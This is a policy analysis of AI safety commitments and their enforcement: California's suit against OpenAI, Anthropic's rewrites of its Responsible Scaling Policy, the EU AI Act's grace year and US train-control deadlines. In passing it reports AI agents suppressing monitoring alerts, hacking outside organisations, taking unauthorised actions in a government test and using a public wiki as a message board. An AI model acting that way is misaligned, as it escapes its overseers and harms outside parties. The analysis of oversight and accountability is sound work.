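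The state wants repayment of money, the surrender of profits and court orders to end the practices. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents and treated each as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count far more violations, for example one for each customer it finds OpenAI misled. The orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

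OpenAI rejects the claim that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such incidents. It also says it has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to.

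OpenAI has a point about disclosure. Bonta supports his case partly with the company's own publications, including an October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. If disclosures mainly end up as evidence in lawsuits, other companies will publish less. A regulator who wants to encourage good faith should be more lenient about faults a company reports than about faults it hides.

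That argument is much weaker for the incidents that OpenAI did not publish. Some may have been trivial, and lawyers at honest companies also resist broad subpoenas. Only 47 days passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, which is not long for a large request. But a company that wants credit for transparency can at least give the state a complete list in confidence. Vinyas (2026), in the LessWrong post *Vinyas's Shortform*, argues that if OpenAI did stonewall, its public statements about transparency are hard to accept as good faith. That seems right, but it depends on whether OpenAI did stonewall.

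Two of OpenAI's earlier actions are of little help in judging the company. In October 2025, Bonta accepted its corporate restructuring after securing concessions that included a promise that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Nobody can check that promise without first agreeing on what "prioritized" means. In August 2026, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Supporting a stricter law is a bigger step than signing a pledge, because the law would bind the company, but a company under investigation would also have reason to ask for one.

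The allegations remain unproven. In late November the case was still at an early stage, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". If the case goes forward, the most useful evidence for judging OpenAI's good faith would be the full list of incidents, with the date the company learned of each and why it did or did not publish it.

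## Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy

A company can usually rewrite a rule it finds inconvenient instead of breaking it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. The biggest revision, version 3.0, removed the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. That version reflects some learning and some retreat. A revision is learning when the company has found that the old rule did not reduce risk as intended, and retreat when the rule would still have reduced risk but the company no longer wants to accept the burden of following it.

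### From a promise to a recommendation

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes the promise to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

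Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* widened the exception in October 2024. Under the footnote as worded in version 2.2, from May 2025, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The main text still read like a firm promise to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security than Anthropic had.

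Some of the smaller changes look like learning from experience. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic prompting techniques out of others. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

The changes of spring 2025 are harder to judge. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by employees who can access the systems that run its models. It put that standard into effect eight days later. Anthropic said the main danger came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, which theft by an employee would hardly affect. That is a decent reason, but a company that could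 not meet the original standard would also have narrowed it just before it took effect.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards but turns the stricter ones for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay development of models that could compress two years of AI progress into one if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It does not promise a delay if it is in a close race with a competitor that lacks those safeguards.

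### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

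The competitors' commitments did depend partly on what other developers did. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI must say so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would put development or deployment on hold, or take extra precautions, if a model neared a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its own use of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its first framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release it from the promise. Anthropic's commitment to pause was the firmest of the four, at least on paper, and its removal leaves regulators little to hold the other companies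 to.

Anthropic (2026) also argued that its tests had not produced the clear results the policy required. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Meanwhile, the federal government had done little, and researchers at RAND considered the strictest level of security "currently not possible".

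Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, adds a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

A simple model shows how such pressure works. Suppose a company loses *C* if it wrongly declares that a model has crossed a threshold, and *M* if it misses a real crossing. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, a company that wants to keep its expected losses low will declare a crossing only when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

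*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the company declares that a threshold has been crossed once it is more than 50% sure. If a false alarm means a long pause that is nine times as bad as a miss, the company waits until it is 90% sure. A stricter consequence therefore leads the company to demand more evidence before it admits that the rule applies.

On 10 February 2026, just before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

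### The critics' case

Critics argue that a promise was never a constraint if a company drops it once keeping it requires sacrifice. A pause would matter most when models were powerful, safeguards were not ready and rivals were close behind. Anthropic removed its promise to pause as that situation approached.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They add that some people lost trust because Anthropic had let its commitment to pause seem more binding than it was. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also does not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, which is close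 to the critics' view.

The old policy did sometimes constrain Anthropic. Karnofsky credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. So the policy changed the company's behaviour when compliance was demanding but possible, but Anthropic abandoned the promise when it thought compliance would be ruinous. A regulator should probably expect the same of any voluntary promise that carries no penalty for breaking it.

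The argument about pressure has another weakness. If Anthropic could not judge its models fairly while a pause depended on the result, it could have kept its commitment to pause and let an outsider judge them. Karnofsky replies that outside review was still experimental, that few organisations were both expert and independent, and that Anthropic would struggle to rebut a mistaken reviewer without revealing secrets. These difficulties are real, but they are reasons to build up outside review before changing the rule.

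Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They are partly right, because a regulator gains from knowing that the pause was unreliable, but this honesty does not replace the missing safeguard.

### Dated goals and what happened to them

Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It also says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve it. The table shows what Anthropic had reported by its latest update, on 19 October 2026.

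| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious research projects on security | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how keeping more data could improve safeguards | Done on 29 March; in May Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Finish the first phase of the security projects | Moved from 15 May to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Done by July, by Anthropic's reckoning |
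| Build an internal system that finds more flaws than outside bug hunters | Done before the target of 1 January 2027 |
| Check that Claude models follow their constitution, the document that describes how they should behave | Partly done, then retired |

The result for the flaw-finding system is the best supported of these. Anthropic compared the system with the best human entries in its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, which outsiders will need in order to check the figures.

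The delayed security goal is more ambiguous. Anthropic announced the delay ten days before the original deadline, set a new date, and said it needed the staff for more basic security work. One would hope for this kind of early notice and explanation from an honest company. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of highly secure working environments but had not concentrated on matching physical security. Evaluators could disagree about whether that counts as "broadly achieved".

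Anthropic retired the constitution goal after doing less than planned to challenge its own arguments that the models were safe. It had also stopped routine checks on a sample of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason, but a company that had lost interest could give the same one.

The next deadline is 15 December 2026, for a proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. A second policy goal, on how governments could control the pace of AI development, is due on 15 January 2027. Anthropic can meet it by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal, so meeting it will be weak evidence. Two harder goals are due on 1 January: a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human help, and central records of all critical AI development inside the company.

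### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic now also has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why Anthropic went ahead with them. The first came out with version 3.0 of the policy, and another followed in August.

Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. That threshold is very high, but Anthropic has done more than the policy requires. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers one part of the August report. METR saw a private version of the report and much other non-public data. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose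 that Anthropic had done so.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement arose even though crossing the threshold no longer triggered an automatic pause. It may have been an honest difference over a hard measurement, but it may also mean that the pause was not the only source of pressure on such judgments, since companies don't like to announce that their products have become more dangerous. Either way, METR had good access and could offer a second opinion, which Anthropic's own report could not.

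### Pausing without a rule

Anthropic nevertheless stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after two incidents that it reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its own models hacked Hugging Face.

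On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another slowdown, but news outlets disagreed about what he had promised. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that pauses only releases can keep making its internal models more capable.

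These pauses count in Anthropic's favour. Stopping work is a far greater sacrifice than editing a document, and version 3.1 of the policy had already made clear that the company remained free to pause. The pauses also weaken the claim that a company in a race would lose too much by stopping alone, though a few weeks is much less than the years Karnofsky feared. But nobody outside Anthropic can say when it would have to pause, or accuse it of breaking a promise if it didn't. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

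### Two sets of commitments

Anthropic sets out its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. In version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains that it wants the policy to focus on the most important measures against catastrophe and will address other legal requirements separately.

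SB 53 binds a company only to the framework it publishes under the law. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, such as the schedule for risk reports, it may not have violated the act. It can also rewrite that promise without changing the framework. The state might still sue under its consumer protection law if the promise had misled the public, as it has done with OpenAI, but that would be slower and less certain.

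The compliance framework is broader than the voluntary policy in at least one respect. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped its references to hacking without explanation, while the compliance framework covers it. Five months later, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The first risk to materialise was therefore one that the more ambitious document no longer mentioned.

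There is a fair case for having two documents, because companies would make fewer ambitious promises if every one could lead to a fine. But observers should not give a company credit for voluntary promises as if they were legally enforceable. A simple remedy would be a public table listing each promise, the document that contains it and what happens if the company breaks it.

### Four checks for a revised commitment

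An observer should first consider when a company changed a rule, because a change made just before a burdensome obligation takes effect has an obvious motive, while a much earlier one may reflect a rethink. The timing of version 3.0 is mixed evidence. Anthropic had not found that any model required a pause, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. But the rewrite came two weeks after the close call on Claude Opus 4.6, and version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. Karnofsky also writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the most burdensome thresholds within two years, so Anthropic acted before the old rule applied, but perhaps not long before.

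Published reasons help because outsiders can test them later, and a comparison of the old and new text makes it harder to hide a retreat. Anthropic did well on reasons and less well on the comparison. Its announcement and Karnofsky's post explain the thinking at length, including the parts that embarrass the company. But the official announcement never mentions pausing, although Karnofsky calls the move away from implied promises to pause "the biggest change". Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, has marked-up comparisons for the minor revisions since April but none for version 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a readable table of old promises and their replacements. Williams and Freund had to work out much of that comparison themselves.

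Outside review is most useful before a revision takes effect, while the company can still change it. Version 3.0 only partly passes this check. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw an early draft. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes his comment to TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode". Karnofsky mentions private feedback from others. But no outsider published an assessment before the new policy took effect, so the public cannot tell what the reviewers objected to or whether Anthropic listened. METR had also helped invent this kind of policy, so it was well informed but not entirely detached.

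The hardest check is whether an equal or stronger duty replaced the old one. Anthropic removed a duty to pause and added duties to report. The reporting duties are useful, and version 3.2 strengthened them in April by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But they don't require Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model, so version 3.0 fails this check on pausing, even if the old promise was weaker than it looked. Anthropic could still repair much of the loss by promising to let an outside reviewer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and to delay the model's release until the review is public.

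## The European Union's good-faith year for AI companies

Companies cannot rewrite the European Union's AI Act as Anthropic could its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. But the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, promised that for the first year it would presume good faith if a company had signed a voluntary code and not yet done everything in it.

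### The Act and its Code of Practice

General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks. Every company that offers one in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

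These duties are broad, so the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, that explains how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the AI Office's parent body, says in its general questions and answers that the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Code adds no duties to those in the Act, but following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

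Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

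### "Will not" and "will not necessarily"

The European Commission described the presumption of good faith in its general questions and answers and, slightly more cautiously, in a set of answers for companies thinking of signing.

| | General questions and answers | Answers on signing |
|---|---|---|
| If a signatory has not implemented everything at once | The Office "will not" consider its commitments broken | The Office "will not necessarily" consider them broken |
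| Breaches of the Act itself | The Office will not reproach the company | Not mentioned |
| Reason | To keep models coming to market without delays | Some measures, such as cybersecurity, take time, and the Code was new |
| End of the presumption | 2 August 2026, when fines become possible | No date |

The difference matters for a company that signed in July 2025 and then did nothing about security for eleven months. "Will not" appears to protect it for the whole year. "Will not necessarily" lets the Office find that it broke its commitments, because a company that never started can't claim it needed more time to finish. But both texts also say that the Office "will consider them to act in good faith", without "necessarily". Even under the more cautious wording, the Office could therefore find that the company broke its commitments and would still presume its good faith. Neither text describes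 evidence that would overturn that presumption.

Both texts also refer to companies that do not implement everything "immediately after signing". Eleven months is too long to count as "immediately", so the Office could have argued that the protection had run out by then. Stating an end date would have been better.

The Office's concession was limited because the Commission had no power to fine these companies before August 2026. The presumption mostly protected them from public criticism and perhaps from later fines for what they had failed to do that year.

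The Office asked for little in return. To sign, a senior executive filled in a form and emailed it to the Office, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The Office also wanted cooperation. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Office's July 2025 guidelines promised a "collaborative, staged and proportionate" approach and encouraged companies to get in touch to benefit from it. But the presumption came with no dated milestones, unlike the extra time that regulators have given railways and satellite operators, so everything was due on the last day.

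To presume good faith is to choose prior odds, which should change only with new evidence. Suppose the Office began the year 80% sure that a signatory was sincere. If it checked nothing, it should still have been 80% sure at the end. Now suppose it checked two independent milestones, and that honest companies meet 70% of their milestones while stalling ones meet 20% (the same made-up figures as before). Its confidence should have risen to 98% if the company met both milestones and fallen to 36% if it missed both.

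### The missing performance indicators

The Code could have supplied such milestones. The AI Act had suggested that codes of practice should include key performance indicators (agreed measures of progress) "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had none. It said readers should not expect any in the final version either, and that it had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

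The drafters gave no separate reason for this, but their drafting principles suggest several. They were trying to simplify the Code and wanted lighter procedures for small companies. They expected the technology to change quickly and hoped that companies would compete to find better methods. They also wanted measures that companies could not easily get around, which meant avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics".

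The worry about proxies is sound, because if the Code had required 50 safety tests for each model, some company would have run 50 easy ones. But a milestone doesn't have to be a proxy. If a company promises that outside experts will try to steal its model files by March and that it will fix the faults they find by June, the AI Office can directly check what it cares about. Reporting is a weaker substitute, because reports without common measures are hard to compare between companies or years. Companies also send the reports to the Office, so the public learns nothing from them unless somebody publishes them.

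### What happened when fines became possible

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

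Reports differ on when the first requests for information went out. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in these matters and so was well placed to know, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests in an interview published two days later, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed them at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), so some outlets date them to September.

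Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions on the subject.

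Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". He thinks the August requests show that it expected companies to have used the time to work out which rules applied to them, draft their documents and either sign the Code or comply in another way. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, then fine the company if it still doesn't answer. False or misleading replies can also lead to fines, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

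Not every company got a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some companies, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the requests went mainly to those not yet in informal contact with the Office. That is a sensible use of a small staff if the informal contacts had already produced the same answers. If they had produced meetings but few documents, the Office was being most lenient with the companies that were best at maintaining good relations with it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the Office did not announce what it had learned.

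### Questions about the escaped agents

That summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations, which tested these informal contacts. On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission was in close contact with both companies and that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

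*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices is the most useful for judging good faith, because a company that has changed its practices can show when it did so and who did the work.

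In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said that the company had filed an incident report. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when the Commission received OpenAI's report. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it in public. The incident report would count clearly in OpenAI's favour if the company filed it within days of the discovery, but not if it did so just before the news came out.

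The Commission had announced no findings against any company by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

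The Act may also not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers contested the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code's third draft partly supports that view, because it required signatories to start assessing and reducing risks during a model's development. A company that signed up to this and now claims the research exemption may be right in law, but it would be taking a narrower view of its duties than the one it accepted in return for the benefits of signing.

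### Models already on the market

Companies have another year, until 2 August 2027, to bring models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line. A model released in September 2025 had to comply from the start. Older models probably get more time because a company can't easily go back and document training it finished before the rules applied.

The delay covers models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were already out by then. It probably matters little for the most dangerous abilities, because companies replace their leading models within months, and the replacements get no extra time. Updates are the weak point, because a company could argue that a much improved version is still the old model, much as Google argued that tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the new Deep Think. The Office should ask for the release date of each version that a company treats as old and the results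 of any tests the company has run since.

### Was the year justified?

The best argument for the grace year is that the EU published the Code late. It was due on 2 May 2025 and came out ten weeks later, which left companies 23 days before their duties began, too little time for anyone to build strong protection against theft. If the regulator had called every signatory a lawbreaker on 2 August, it would have learned nothing about which of them were trying to comply, and it would have given other companies a reason not to sign.

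The Office was also short-staffed. It had 145 staff in July 2026, but only 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to Soares. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. With so few investigators, the Office has good reason to rely on companies' help, and companies talk more freely when they aren't preparing a defence.

The argument from newness is weaker for the Code's safety framework requirement, because the best-known signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, had promised in Seoul more than a year earlier to publish one. Mistral still had not done so by July 2026, about a year after signing the Code. It may have given a framework to the AI Office privately, or the Office may not count its models among the most advanced, but the public cannot tell whether either is true.

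Critics can also object that the presumption rewarded signing more than complying. The Commission expected companies outside the Code to report what they had done, for instance in a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with the Code's, and warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that complied fully but refused to sign could therefore face closer scrutiny than one that signed and did half the work. The Commission replies that it knows less about companies outside the Code, but this is true only if signatories tell it what they are doing.

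Signatories may not have told the Commission enough. It found the documents from two prominent signatories insufficient as soon as there was a serious incident to explain. This is limited evidence, because a regulator will nearly always want more after such an incident than a company first provides. But in November, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament made the same complaint about the system as a whole. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they wrote that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

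On balance, the Office was right to give companies time, but it should have asked for more in exchange. It could monitor them while they used that time.

### What the Office could have collected

The Office could not compel companies to hand over documents during the first year, but it could have made the presumption of good faith conditional on receiving them. It wanted a gap analysis from companies that refused to sign, so it should also have asked for one from signatories that admitted they were unfinished. Within a month of signing, each company could have listed what it had done and given a date and a responsible manager for everything else. An honest company needs such a list anyway. A stalling company would have had to either set dates it expected to miss or explain why it had none.

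The case for extra time was strongest for security, the example the Commission itself gave. The Office could have asked for signs of work in progress, such as budgets, contracts, new staff and the results of outsiders' attempts to break in. A struggling company would have had records of its failed attempts to improve security.

Other parts of the Code take much less time. Companies must name who is responsible for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is done properly, and must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, but it appeared on 28 October 2026, nearly three months after the grace year ended. A company can appoint four people in a few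 weeks, so difficult science or slow construction would hardly have excused one that had named nobody by the spring.

The summary of training data would have been another good early test, because it is public and the company already has most of the information. Euractiv found that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none. Some may have feared copyright lawsuits, which is understandable but doesn't mean they were unable to comply. One late summary is weak evidence of whether a company will protect its models from theft, but if a company is late with everything, easy or hard, lack of time is probably not the only reason.

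None of this would have overwhelmed the Office. Quarterly updates from only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI would have come to 28 documents a year. The Office could then have published a short table showing how many commitments each company had completed, without the security details.

The Commission can still get promises with dates. Before it orders a company to act, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission can then make these binding. If it investigates OpenAI and Anthropic, it could use that dialogue to get a date for each change to their testing and security, and an outside check that each change has been made.

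## Train control and satellite licences: extra time tied to milestones

The EU gave AI companies a year without asking for milestones. American regulators required late railroads and satellite companies that wanted more time to show specific progress, put money at risk, or both. Most of the outcomes are now known, so these cases give some idea of which evidence is worth asking for.

### The train control deadline

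Positive train control brakes a train automatically if the driver fails to. A computer in the locomotive receives signals and speed limits by radio, compares them with the train's position and speed, and stops the train if it is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. A railroad has to equip its locomotives and tracks and obtain radio spectrum. Its equipment must also work with other railroads' equipment, because railroads often run trains on each other's lines.

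Congress made the system compulsory in 2008, after several serious accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) explains that the law covered many passenger and freight railroads and defined the system by what it should prevent, without specifying technical details. The railroads had until 31 December 2015 to comply.

In August 2015, the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail safety regulator, warned Congress in its *Positive Train Control Status Report* that most railroads would miss the deadline. A month later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gave figures for 29 railroads in *Positive Train Control*. Only five expected to have the system working on their own tracks in time. Twenty expected to finish one to five years late, and three had no completion date.

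Most of the industry was about to miss the deadline, so Congress moved it to the end of 2018. A railroad could get up to two more years if it qualified.

### Conditions for the last two years

The U.S. Code (2018) and the U.S. Department of Transportation set out the conditions. By the end of 2018, a railroad had to have:

- installed all the hardware in its plan
- acquired all the radio spectrum it needed
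- trained its staff to use the system
- started running trains with the system in ordinary service, on most of the required network for Amtrak and the largest freight railroads, and on at least one section for the others
- set a schedule for finishing as soon as practicable, and by the end of 2020 at the latest
- certified in writing that it would comply by the date in its schedule

The regulator had 90 days to review each request. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it had to approve the extension if the railroad met every condition, and the extra time was only for "non-hardware, operational" work. The Federal Railroad Administration (2018) gave testing, certification and interoperability as examples of such work. A railroad that had not bought its equipment therefore could not get two more years to buy it.

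This made the extension unattractive to a railroad that was stalling, because the main reason to stall was to avoid the expense, and a railroad could qualify only after paying for much of the system. The regulator also didn't have to judge whether a railroad was sincere, since its inspectors could count radios and check where trains were running.

The conditions also showed early that some railroads might miss the deadline. In early 2018, GAO found that 14 commuter railroads planned to start field tests less than a year before the deadline, although the regulator estimated that such tests took at least a year. GAO calculated that between 7 and 19 commuter railroads might neither finish on time nor qualify for the extension by running trains in service. Later that year, GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018) reported on all forty railroads then covered, and the trade publication HSToday reported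 GAO's figures for passenger railroads.

| Date | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Twelve railroads most at risk of missing both the deadline and the conditions for an extension | Federal Railroad Administration |
| June 2018 | Many railroads still installing equipment or in early testing | GAO |
| Autumn 2018 | Two-thirds of passenger railroads had installed over 90% of their equipment; 19 of 28 commuter railroads had begun field tests, but only 8 had begun trials in ordinary service | HSToday |
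| End of 2018 | Four railroads reported that they had finished | U.S. Department of Transportation |
| December 2020 | The system was in operation on all 57,536 required route miles | Federal Railroad Administration (2020) |

The autumn figures show why the law required more than hardware. Fewer than a third of the commuter lines had tried the system with passengers on board, although most passenger railroads would have looked nearly done to a regulator who counted only equipment.

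That condition was also the easiest to relax. Congress let the regulator set a different test for the smaller railroads, and GAO noted that this could change how many qualified. The flexibility seems to have done little harm, since all 41 railroads that the law covered by the end finished, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. But a regulator who can soften the hardest condition will come under pressure to do so, and in other cases that may do more harm.

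The industry finished two days before the final deadline and twelve years after the law passed. That month, the Amtrak Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Security* (2020) found that Amtrak could not fully measure the system's reliability. A company can install a safeguard without knowing how often it fails, and the 2018 conditions mainly tested installation.

### What the waiting cost

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has said that the train control system could have prevented numerous fatal crashes, according to Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020). Many of those crashes happened before any deadline had passed. Only crashes after 2015, on lines that should have had the system by then, can be attributed to the extra time.

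In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at almost 80 mph and derailed, killing three passengers. Investigators concluded that a working train control system would have prevented the derailment.

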